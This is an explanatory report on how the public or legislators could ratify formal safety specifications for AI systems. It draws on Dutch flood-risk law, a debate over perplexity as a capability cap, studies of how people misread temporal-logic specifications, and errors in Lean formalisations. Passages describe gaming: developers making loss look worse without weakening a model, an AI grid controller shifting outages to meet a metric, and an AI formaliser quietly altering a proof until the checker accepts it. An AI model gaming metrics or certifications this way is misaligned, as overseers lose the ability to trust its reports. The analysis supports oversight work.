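In a large, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes), a flood kills about 1 in 100 of the people still there. If nobody leaves in time, the yearly probability of a flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000. If 90 per cent leave first, it can be as high as 1 in 100.

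The advisers also calculated the level of protection that minimized the total of dike-strengthening costs and remaining expected damage. They valued each death at €6.7 million and the losses and inconvenience of each person in a flooded area at €12,500. They based each standard on the stricter of this result and the limit for individuals, which was decisive for about a third of the stretches. They also checked the standards against a national F-N curve. With every dike up to standard, the yearly probability of a flood with 10,000 deaths would be about 1 in 100,000, which they found low enough. The standards for six stretches also reflect the unusually large number of people who could die there. The law covers 234 stretches, and the strictest limit is one in a million.

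No member of parliament could weigh 234 probabilities one by one, but the principle behind them was easy to find. The bill, *Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten* from the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), gives the limit of 1 in 100,000 for individuals in its opening words. Officials used the same figure to explain the policy to the public. *What are the consequences of the new policy*, from the Delta Programme for national flood protection, promises this level of protection to "every individual living behind the dikes".

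That promise is simpler than the calculation, which uses the average death rate in a neighbourhood and the average share of people who leave. In the deep polder with 90 per cent evacuation, a bedridden resident who can't leave faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the promised limit. According to ENW, a flood also counts under the law only if it causes deaths or substantial economic damage, and "substantial" is not defined. In practice, an area normally doesn't count as flooded if the average water depth across its postcode stays below 20 centimetres. So the Dutch parliament approved the thresholds but only part of the definitions.

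The Tweede Kamer's official record, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2016), shows that only three members attended the committee debate on 4 July 2016 and that they finished their opening speeches within 18 minutes. They asked who would pay if a dike failed, whether the new computer systems would be ready and whether historic windmills could serve as backup pumps. In their speeches, none of them questioned the limit of 1 in 100,000 or mentioned the value placed on a life. One member pointed out that engineers disagreed about the models used to judge the dikes along the Markermeer, a large lake. Those models were not part of the vote, because the government was still preparing the rules for assessing dikes.

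The minister took the small number of questions as a sign of support, and thought long consultation beforehand partly explained the low interest. Some evidence supports this view. Five parties had already endorsed the change in writing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2016), and the minister recalled an enormous national discussion of the new standards. But members who found the numbers too hard to question would also have stayed silent. The organisers of a grid vote would have to test what legislators understood to tell agreement from incomprehension.

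The Dutch approach separated the risk limits from technical estimates that change more often. A new forecast of economic growth does not by itself change the limits, but the law requires an evaluation every twelve years. Parliament received the results of one in January 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). Residents got less power to object. The minister told the committee that residents could use the limits in court mainly indirectly, for example by challenging a plan to strengthen a dike.

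### When a number stops tracking what people care about

The older Dutch rules show how misleading a bare number can be. In the 1960s the Delta Commission, which advised the government, calculated that a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year would be right for the South Holland dikes. The eventual standard was 1 in 10,000, but that was the yearly chance of a water level the dikes had to withstand safely, not the chance of a flood. The new limits there are flood probabilities between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000. Several look laxer than the old figure, but ENW thinks the new requirements are stricter in practice for almost every stretch in the country, mainly because they account for longer dikes having more places to fail.

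AI developers had a similar argument in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so a lower figure means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

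On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and they backed perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

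Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that developers measure loss after the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's skill at science and programming comes from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

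| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Suppose voters had approved a rule against any model with a loss below 0.89, believing it would stop the most capable systems. The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

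Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. The third objection is that a cap on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe.

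Ivanov also estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Across 19 models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which is uncertain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this slowdown may still be worth having.

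Even the loss figure depends on the test material. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Companies also divide text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A voter or regulator therefore cannot interpret "0.89" until someone specifies the text and the units. Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

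The grid's 0.001 could fail in the same ways. It stands for a reliable supply of electricity but measures only large, long blackouts, so a controller that has to meet it may shift outages into short power cuts and onto homes with shared meters. If people approve only the number, the operator can report perfect compliance while the supply gets worse. People should approve the aim as well as the number, and the regulator should be required to tell them when meeting the number no longer serves the aim. For the grid, the regulator could publish the total hours without power per home each year next to the count of large blackouts.

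### Three designs for the ballot

**Voters could approve the aim and delegate the rest.** They would endorse a sentence such as "an AI may run the grid if supply stays about as reliable as it is today", and a regulator would settle everything else. Nearly everyone can understand that sentence, and the regulator can correct a bad definition within weeks. Legislatures routinely leave technical detail to regulators. But the sentence rules out very little. The regulator could average the ten models, count metered accounts and ignore cuts of under six hours without clearly exceeding its mandate. This design suits systems that can do only limited harm and that people can switch off quickly.

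One option is for voters or legislators to approve the aim, the 0.001 threshold and the meaning of each term, and leave the models and the verifier to experts. This puts most of the value judgements to a vote. The Dutch parliament did something similar. The weakness is that approving "at most 0.001" doesn't settle whether the limit applies in every model or on average. Voters or legislators therefore also have to approve the rule for combining models and the procedure for adding models to M and removing them.

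The approvers also need to see a price beside each threshold. Suppose that a limit of 0.0005 instead of 0.001 would add €4 to the yearly bill of each of ten million households. The total yearly risk of a large blackout would fall only from 2.1 to 2.05 per cent, so the country would be paying €80 billion for each one it avoided. Many people would agree to pay the €4 if the change were described as "halving the risk from the AI".

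People could be asked to **approve the whole package**, including every layer down to the models and the verifier's code. Nobody could then weaken the limit by changing a part that was left off the ballot, and states that distrust one another may insist on this. But few people could judge most of what they were approving, and correcting a faulty model might require another vote.

A vote on a whole package usually comes down to yes or no. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to use such answers to find a proposal that everyone accepts. In its model, each stakeholder accepts a proposal only if it meets a private minimum standard, such as the performance of the system already in use. The method keeps adjusting a mixture of the available options until everyone accepts it, or proves that no acceptable mixture exists. In one example,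 three stakeholders each reject a different option, but all of them accept a mixture that uses the options 25, 60 and 15 per cent of the time. On the grid, a mixture might mean running a cautious controller in winter and a cheaper one in summer. If no mixture works, the engineers have to design better options.

The number of questions grows with the number of stakeholders, so the method is better suited to a dozen organisations than to an electorate. It also assumes that all stakeholders can tell whether a proposal meets their own standard. A household that doesn't know about the cuts of five hours and fifty minutes can't do that, but the method would still count its yes as a real acceptance.

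For the grid, the second design is the best of the three, provided the ballot includes the rule for combining models. People vote on the choices that affect them, and engineers can fix a transformer model without a referendum. But if the operator or the government could quietly choose the experts who control M, this design would offer little more protection than the first. The ballot should therefore also name the body that appoints those experts and give critics of the AI the right to propose their own models.

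## Testing whether people understand the specification

If voters approve the aim, the threshold, the definitions and the rule for combining models, they have only a few sentences of specification to judge, but the organiser still needs to know whether they can tell what those sentences allow. There is no real ratification to study, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people read short specifications for robots and predicted what the robots might do.

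### Reading the rules of a simple game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each specification limited the plans blue could follow, and participants had to say whether every permitted plan would win. Most participants had little or no knowledge of formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, but 13 knew them well. Everyone received an introduction and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases for a small payment per correct answer.

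The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which combines measured quantities with time limits and words such as "always" and "eventually". Readers can miss that a specification allows a losing plan. Take an invented rule, "Be at the flag at some moment in the first 20 steps, and be at home at some moment in the first 20 steps". A robot that starts at home and stops at the flag obeys this rule but loses, because it never carries the flag back. A specification is invalid if it permits even one losing plan, so readers have to think about everything it permits. Voters face the same task with the grid specification.

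Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. On average, participants answered 45 per cent of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They liked the English best, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Even an accurate plain-language version may feel clearer without helping people work out what the specification allows.

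Participants judged specifications valid more often than not, even when the specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident in their answers, and equally so when they were wrong. Organisers therefore can't rely on experts' confidence to tell whether they understand a text.

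### Making people work through examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to produce examples. In the study, 55 adults each judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

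Average accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. People who only answered scored 62 per cent, those who drew routes without feedback 66, and those who drew routes with feedback 67. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid, so the bias towards approval did not recur.

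The routes people drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification. But when a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, and took these as evidence that no losing route existed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way it could do so within the rules. A voter could likewise ask how an operator who cared only about cost would run the grid without breaking the specification.

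### What guessing would have scored

The rise from 45 to 65 per cent looks like progress, but much of it comes from the number of possible answers.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
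| Average score | 45% | 65% |

In the first study, participants chose between "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" and "invalid because blue could lose". Half the specifications were valid, so anyone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent, above the participants' average of 45 per cent. But people who saw that a specification was faulty and named the wrong fault got no credit, so the average understates how well they would have done on a yes-or-no question, which is all that voters would have to answer on a ballot.

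A rough correction assumes that people know some answers and guess the rest at random:

share known = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

This gives about 18 per cent for the first study and 30 per cent for the second. The correction is crude, because participants in the first study leaned towards "valid" instead of guessing evenly. The remaining gap may have several causes, including the different game and the exclusion of eight people who gave up during the second study. Both studies suggest that most people are still unreliable at this task after a single session of instruction.

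### How trained readers go wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed. The study tested 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic in the robot games, and students who had taken classes in it. When translating formulas into English, students got 23 or 24 per cent wrong, depending on the year, and researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Both groups did worse when writing formulas for English sentences. Students got 47 per cent wrong in both years, and researchers got 28 per cent wrong.

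Many of the errors followed patterns, and three of these could easily affect a grid specification:

- **A missing "always".** "If the frequency drops, the AI sheds load within a minute" sounds like a standing rule. In temporal logic, without an explicit "always", it applies only to the first moment of operation.
- **A promise hidden in "until".** "Hospitals have backup power until the main supply returns" formally guarantees that the main supply will return. Many readers think the backup could run for ever. About half of one class made this mistake, as did 9 of 11 students in a later round.
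- **An ending that isn't there.** Some readers assume that the backup must switch off when the main supply returns. The formula lets it stay on.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested beginners and specialists. Students who had learned only from a textbook misdescribed 48 per cent of formulas. After a lecture, they misdescribed 39 per cent of a harder set. People who attended a specialist symposium, or worked with those who did, still misdescribed 20 per cent.

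The grid formula's definition of a large blackout depends on the same kind of wording as these, such as whether the six hours must be unbroken, even though the formula looks simpler.

### What newer studies add

Research up to late 2026 has added few direct tests of comprehension. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 postgraduate students rated machine-written specifications about as helpful for understanding programs as reference specifications. But people in the robot games were confident regardless of whether they were right, so such ratings can't replace a test with correct answers. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a better experiment, not yet run, in which engineers new to two formal languages would read the same five specifications in each.

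Two other studies are more encouraging about people's ability to find faults in specifications, especially when that is their job. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) asked ten people to assess specifications that a language model had generated from food-safety regulations and written in a structured form of ordinary English. Of their 105 comments, 61 per cent pointed to a possible problem, and everyone raised at least three. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human reviewers alone caught 9 of 14 specification errors, each in a problem where a machine had already completed a proof of the wrong statement.

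### From robot games to a public vote

Siu and colleagues decline to draw direct conclusions about real-world checking from their game. A public vote differs from it in ways that could help voters. Participants worked alone in one sitting, while voters have months to hear from opponents, journalists and engineers. Once one person notices the weekly cuts to 90,000 households, everyone can read about them. Voters also need not read the formula themselves, as the German court recognised in 2023 when it let them rely on published model calculations.

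Other differences make a vote harder. The game had a few robots and a fixed definition of winning, but people disagree about what a good electricity supply is. The grid specification also involves small probabilities and competing world models, which neither robot study tested. Participants earned money for correct answers, while a voter gains almost nothing from studying the text. Voters may also face people trying to persuade them to accept a specification, which participants did not.

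An organiser therefore can't use the experiments to predict what share of voters would misunderstand the grid specification. But the experiments are good reason not to assume that people understand a text because it is short or in English, or because they say they do. The bias towards approval is less certain, since it was strong in one study and absent in the next, but it would be dangerous enough in a vote that an organiser should check for it.

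### Why a bias towards yes matters in a vote

Majorities can magnify small differences in individual judgement. Suppose that a specification is bad, that 101 people vote on it, and that each independently spots the problem with probability p and votes no. Everyone else votes yes. The probability that at least 51 people vote no is:

P(rejection) = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, added up for k from 51 to 101

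Here k is the number of no votes and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people cast them. The majority rejects the bad specification about 98 per cent of the time if p is 0.6, but only about 2 per cent of the time if p is 0.4. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong, and adding voters makes this worse. With 1,001 voters and p at 0.4, rejection is practically impossible.

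A tendency to say yes can also make the result of a vote uninformative. Suppose people approve 75 per cent of good specifications and 60 per cent of bad ones. They can tell the two apart to some extent, but a majority of 101 voters would approve good specifications almost every time and bad ones 98 per cent of the time. An observer could therefore infer almost nothing about whether a specification was good from the fact that it passed.

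Real voters don't judge independently. If they all rely on one leaflet, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the electorate is no better than a single reader, and the chance of rejecting a bad text falls from 98 per cent to 60 per cent. The calculation shows how much an organiser could gain by raising the share of people who notice a serious problem from just under half to just over half, but it isn't a forecast, because votes also depend on people's bills, jobs and trust in the government.

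### Showing people what the text permits

The hardest step for voters is imagining what the specification allows, so an organiser can show them simulated cases. A voter might see a map of a cold week in January, showing which homes lose power and for how long, and learn that the specification permits this. The voter then only has to decide whether those outages are acceptable.

Software can already generate such cases for some specifications. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote formal definitions of dangerous motorway situations and used a tool that takes a formula and generates an example that fits it. An early definition of "danger" proved too loose when the tool produced an example with two cars too far apart to affect each other. Even for researchers trained in logic, the example was a quick way to find the fault.

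**Random cases** show what usually happens. **Edge cases** lie close to a limit, such as a cut of five hours and fifty minutes when the limit is six hours. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating these automatically, because signal temporal logic can measure by how much a case satisfies a rule. That cut satisfies the limit by ten minutes, while a one-hour cut satisfies it by five hours. **Counterexamples** obey the specification but defeat its purpose, as the weekly cuts do.

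**Contrasting cases** help people choose between two wordings. "Six unbroken hours" and "six hours in total in one day" give the same result for any single power cut lasting up to a day, so a hundred such cases would not reveal the difference. Two four-hour cuts an hour apart would. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds examples one candidate formula allows and another forbids, asks a person to classify them, and discards formulas that conflict with the answers. People with almost no knowledge of the logic needed a median of 8 classifications to work through three candidates and 13 to work through nine. That is manageable for a citizens' panel, though these figures don't measure how often people ended up with the formula they wanted.

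Presentation also affects how useful an example is. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) note in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* that tools usually show one permitted case at a time. This leaves people to guess where the boundary lies. An organiser could put a permitted blackout beside a similar one that counts against the limit. In the crowd-sourced experiments of *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, minimal counterexamples, which are stripped down to their essentials, helped people in some tasks and hindered them in others. Practice on faulty examples may help more. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026), a study of 155 undergraduates using a logic tutor, those who had to repair faulty examples did better in a later test than those who received passive ones.

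Simulated cases are much worse at conveying a small probability. An added risk of 0.001 a year produces one extra blackout in a thousand years on average. A viewer would need to watch about 3,000 simulated years for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If the yearly risk without the AI is 0.020, those years would also contain about 60 ordinary blackouts, and the map would not show which blackouts were extra. An organiser can use cases to explain which events count and which AI systems pass, but has to explain the size of the risk in another way.

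### How many cases are enough

Suppose that a flaw shows up in a fraction f of all cases, and that a voter sees n cases drawn at random. The probability of seeing the flaw at least once is:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A voter who reviews 30 cases has a 26 per cent chance of encountering a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of cases. With 300 cases, the chance rises to 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3 ÷ f cases, where f is the fraction of cases in which the flaw appears. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases, which is more than any voter will review.

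A viewer may also see a flaw without recognising it. A map that shows 1,200 dark buildings may look harmless to somebody who doesn't know that each contains 100 flats. If a viewer notices the problem only half the time it appears, the figures for 30 and 300 cases drop to 14 and 78 per cent.

Dividing the work among many people helps with the first problem. If 100 panel members each see a different set of 30 cases, they cover 3,000, and somebody is almost certain to encounter a flaw that shows up in 1 per cent of cases. But about 74 members will not have seen the flaw, and they can outvote the 26 who have if the panel votes straight away. Members therefore need to report troubling cases, and everyone should see those reports before voting.

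Random cases are also unlikely to include rare disasters. A search program can look for the permitted weeks in which the most people lose power, however unusual those weeks are. But it finds only the harms somebody has programmed it to count. If it counts metered accounts, it will miss the blocks of flats too. Random cases can reveal harms that nobody thought to search for, so an organiser should use both.

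### Who chooses the cases

The arithmetic assumes that someone draws the cases fairly. A developer who wants a yes vote could show 300 accurate simulations and still hide the flaw. Showing only summer weeks would leave out the cold, windless weather in which the grid is weakest, and showing only neighbourhoods of detached houses would hide the problem with shared meters. Viewers would still feel well informed after seeing so many cases. A developer could even let voters choose freely from a library that contained only harmless cases.

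The remedy is to let opponents choose some of the cases. Of 30 cases, an independent body might draw ten at random, the developer might pick ten, and critics of the AI might pick the other ten, with each case labelled to show who chose it. The independent body should publish its method before drawing, including the share of winter weeks, because people can't interpret a random draw without knowing what it was drawn from. Critics need access to the world models, the definitions and enough computing power to search for bad cases. Otherwise, they can only choose from cases the developer has already found.

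Opponents can also mislead voters. A memorable case, such as homes that get ten minutes of electricity between cuts of five hours and fifty minutes, may describe something the proposed controller would never do. For each case, the independent body should therefore check and report whether the specification permits it and how often the proposed controller would produce it. Voters may reasonably care about both. A controller that never uses a loophole today may start using it after an upgrade without violating the specification.

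Even a fair set of 30 cases is consistent with many different specifications that disagree on the next case. Somebody who accepts all 30 has approved those outcomes, but not necessarily everything else the formula permits. Worked cases are best used to find objections while the text is still a draft, and to check afterwards whether people can predict the outcomes of cases they haven't seen.

### A comprehension test before the vote

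An organiser could run such a check on a random sample of 2,000 voters a few months before polling day. Participants would read the official explanation, look up anything they liked, and then judge whether the specification allows what happens in 12 new cases. An independent body would write the cases and keep them secret until the test, so that the official explanation couldn't supply the answers. The correct answer would be "allowed" in six cases and "not allowed" in the other six, so anyone who said "allowed" every time would score only half.

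Half of the cases might look like this, if "doing nothing" means leaving the present operators in charge:

| Case | Does the specification allow it? | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cuts off 90,000 households for five hours every week | Yes | The limit covers every power cut |
| The yearly risk of a large blackout is 0.0200 without the AI and 0.0208 with it, in every model | Yes | The limit applies to the total risk |
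| In every model, the AI prevents large blackouts in 0.6 per cent of years and causes new ones in 0.5 per cent | Yes | Every blackout the AI causes counts against it |
| The AI adds 0.0002 in nine models and 0.008 in the tenth | No | The limit applies to the average |
| The AI adds 0.003 in every model but lowers bills by a tenth | No | Savings can make up for extra risk |
| In every model, a new version adds 0.0008 compared with the previous version and 0.0016 compared with the present operators | No | Each upgrade starts from zero |

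The last column borrows an idea from *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). The tutor bases its wrong answer choices on known misreadings, so a mistake usually shows what the learner believes. By April 2025, users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong, most often because they assumed an "always" that wasn't there. In the grid test, participants could pick a reason for each answer from a list, which would also identify people who are right by accident.

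For each case, participants should say whether the specification allows it and, separately, whether they think it should. People who know that the weekly cuts are allowed understand that part of the text, whether they accept the cuts or object to them. The concern is people who approve the specification because they wrongly believe it forbids the cuts.

The organiser should set the pass mark in advance. Ten correct answers out of 12 would be a reasonable standard for one person, since someone guessing at random would reach it only about 2 per cent of the time. The organiser should also require, say, three-quarters of the sample to be right on each important case. Otherwise, everyone could pass with 11 correct answers but be wrong about the weekly cuts, and the vote would rest on a false belief.

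The same sample can show whether the mistakes affect how people vote. After the test, the organiser would give the correct answers to a randomly chosen half of the participants and ask everyone how they intended to vote. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference in support between the halves of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance, and would mean that the false beliefs were affecting voting intentions. A smaller difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a false belief that shifts only a few votes can still decide a close result.

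The results should never determine who may vote. Some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from the polls, and using a comprehension test this way would invite similar abuse. The test should measure how well the organiser has explained the specification. Members of a parliament could take it anonymously, with only the overall results made public.

If the sample fails, the organiser should improve the explanation and test it on new people with new cases. If people keep getting the same case wrong after several attempts, the drafters should change the specification. For example, if most voters still think "household" means a home after reading three different leaflets that define it as a meter, the easiest solution is to change the specification to count homes.

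## Translating the specification and checking the translation

Suppose the drafters agree to count homes instead of meters. An engineer then has to change the formula, and someone else has to change the official English text to match. If either makes a mistake, the result may be a mistranslation, in which officials present the formal and plain-language texts as equivalent although their meanings differ.

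Drafters first write what people want in logic, which researchers call autoformalisation when an AI does it. Someone then turns the logic into a full translation, a clause-by-clause version in plain language. (The few lines on a ballot paper raise separate problems because they leave out most of the text.) An error in the first step means the formula doesn't limit what people wanted to limit, while an error in the second means people approve a text that differs in meaning from the one the verifier uses.

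Mathematics offers the best evidence on how often this happens, because researchers have translated thousands of mathematical statements and recorded their mistakes.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs so that a small program can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms. But Lean doesn't check that the theorem matches the English sentence it is supposed to express. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, in which an AI asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are provable, so Lean accepts a proof of the wrong one.

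A grid certificate has the same limitation. It is still valid if the formula counts meters and the public text says homes.

AI systems often formalise a proof by writing a version, submitting it to Lean and revising it until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward staying close to the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. A mathematician might welcome the repair, but Lean's acceptance of the new proof was not evidence that the user's proof was correct. A similar repair to a specification could change a policy without a vote on the change.

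### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a suitable external force acts on the fluid, and published the proof both as a paper and in Lean.

The main theorem is proved in Lean. OpenAI took its formal statement from a public collection of problems, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), and changed only technical details such as notation. This is a good model for a safety specification, because a developer who has to meet a formula that other people have already written and published can't adjust it to suit the system.

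The steps leading to the theorem match less well. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code, including a lemma about reversing a certain kind of differentiation:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

F is the function the lemma starts from, N⁻¹F is the result of the reversal, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. ‖F‖ₘ means the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's estimate requires four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version requires five. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more information about F. The paper and the Lean version also give different bounds on the effect of pressure and use different arguments for them.

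Bastounis and colleagues show that the argument people read is not the one Lean checked, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch matters little to mathematicians who only want to know whether the theorem is true, because the final statement is sound. It would matter more in a specification, because almost every line states what the AI may do. A change from four to five, for example, would matter a great deal if the numbers were hours without electricity.

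### How often formal statements are wrong

The Formal Conjectures collection, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers call an unfaithful formal statement a misformalisation, and they distinguish three levels by where the fault lies. They have fixed 291 misformalisations so far.

| Level | What went wrong | Cases fixed | A similar mistake in the grid example |
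|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The English was clear, but the formal text didn't match it | 252 | The formula uses the average over the models instead of every model |
| Underspecified | The English left out something that experts take for granted | 23 | Nobody wrote that power cuts requested by the customer don't count |
| Source | The English was not what its author meant | 16 | A typing error turns 100,000 households into 1,000,000 |

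Of the translation errors, 140 misrepresented the English, for example by dropping a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats some object. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. The counts include only mistakes that somebody found, and source errors may be underrepresented because a Lean expert needs knowledge of the subject to recognise them.

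*Formal Conjectures* describes a repair cycle that drafters of a specification could copy:

1. A contributor writes the formal statement next to the English one, now usually with the help of AI.
2. A person who knows both Lean and the subject reviews it, often using language models to compare it with the source.
3. Contributors prove simple facts that should hold if a new definition is right. The collection contains 2,144 of these tests.
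4. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results. Most of the results they inspect reveal a misformalisation.
5. Maintainers correct the formal text and, where the fault lies in the source, ask its author to correct that too.

Some errors still get through. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals, four were unprovable as written, and three made a weaker claim than intended. Weaker claims would be the most dangerous of these errors in a safety specification, because an AI could pass certification without meeting everything people had approved. Drafters would probably notice an unprovable requirement sooner, since no controller could pass.

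miniF2F, an older collection that had been checked less, was much less accurate. It contains 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and researchers had used it for years to compare AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and English versions disagreed in more than half of the problems. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable as written, and many others were much easier than the original problems. The paper corrected more than 300 formal statements.

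Ospanov and colleagues also tested an automated check of translations. One AI system translated each problem into Lean, a second translated it back into English, and a third judged whether the two English versions matched. The AI judge accepted about 97 per cent of the translations, but human experts accepted only about 66 per cent. The translating system had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and when it had only one, the judge was usually stricter than the experts. They suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. An organiser should therefore ask how many versions a drafter tried before an automated check approved one.

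These were 2025 models, but a larger project in 2026 had similar trouble. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues report that Jack McCarthy examined that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

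### Words that refer to the world

A grid specification is harder to translate because "household", unlike "odd" and "prime", has no exact definition. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separated translating the logic from linking phrases to the right items in the modelled world, using instructions for warehouse robots, traffic lights and rescue robots. When placeholders replaced the phrases about the world, the best system translated the logic perfectly. Language models did much worse at linking phrases to items, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" to "wine glass", and got between 14 and 82 per cent right depending on the setting. The best complete system got between 46 and 60 per cent of specifications right.

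The linking models were small and are now old, so current ones should score higher. But the study explains why a specification can look right to a logician and still be wrong. For example, "more than 100,000 households" has the same logical form whether the program counts homes or meters.

Sometimes the English doesn't settle what the formal specification should say. People who ask for "a grid about as reliable as today's" may never have thought about whether planned power cuts should count. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at which Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned the idea that writing a specification is translation. In Castillo-Effen's study of drone design, AI agents tended to decide on details too early. They produced well-formed documents that could not do the job of a specification, which Castillo-Effen called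 "specifictions". Human designers reformulated the problem before formalising it.

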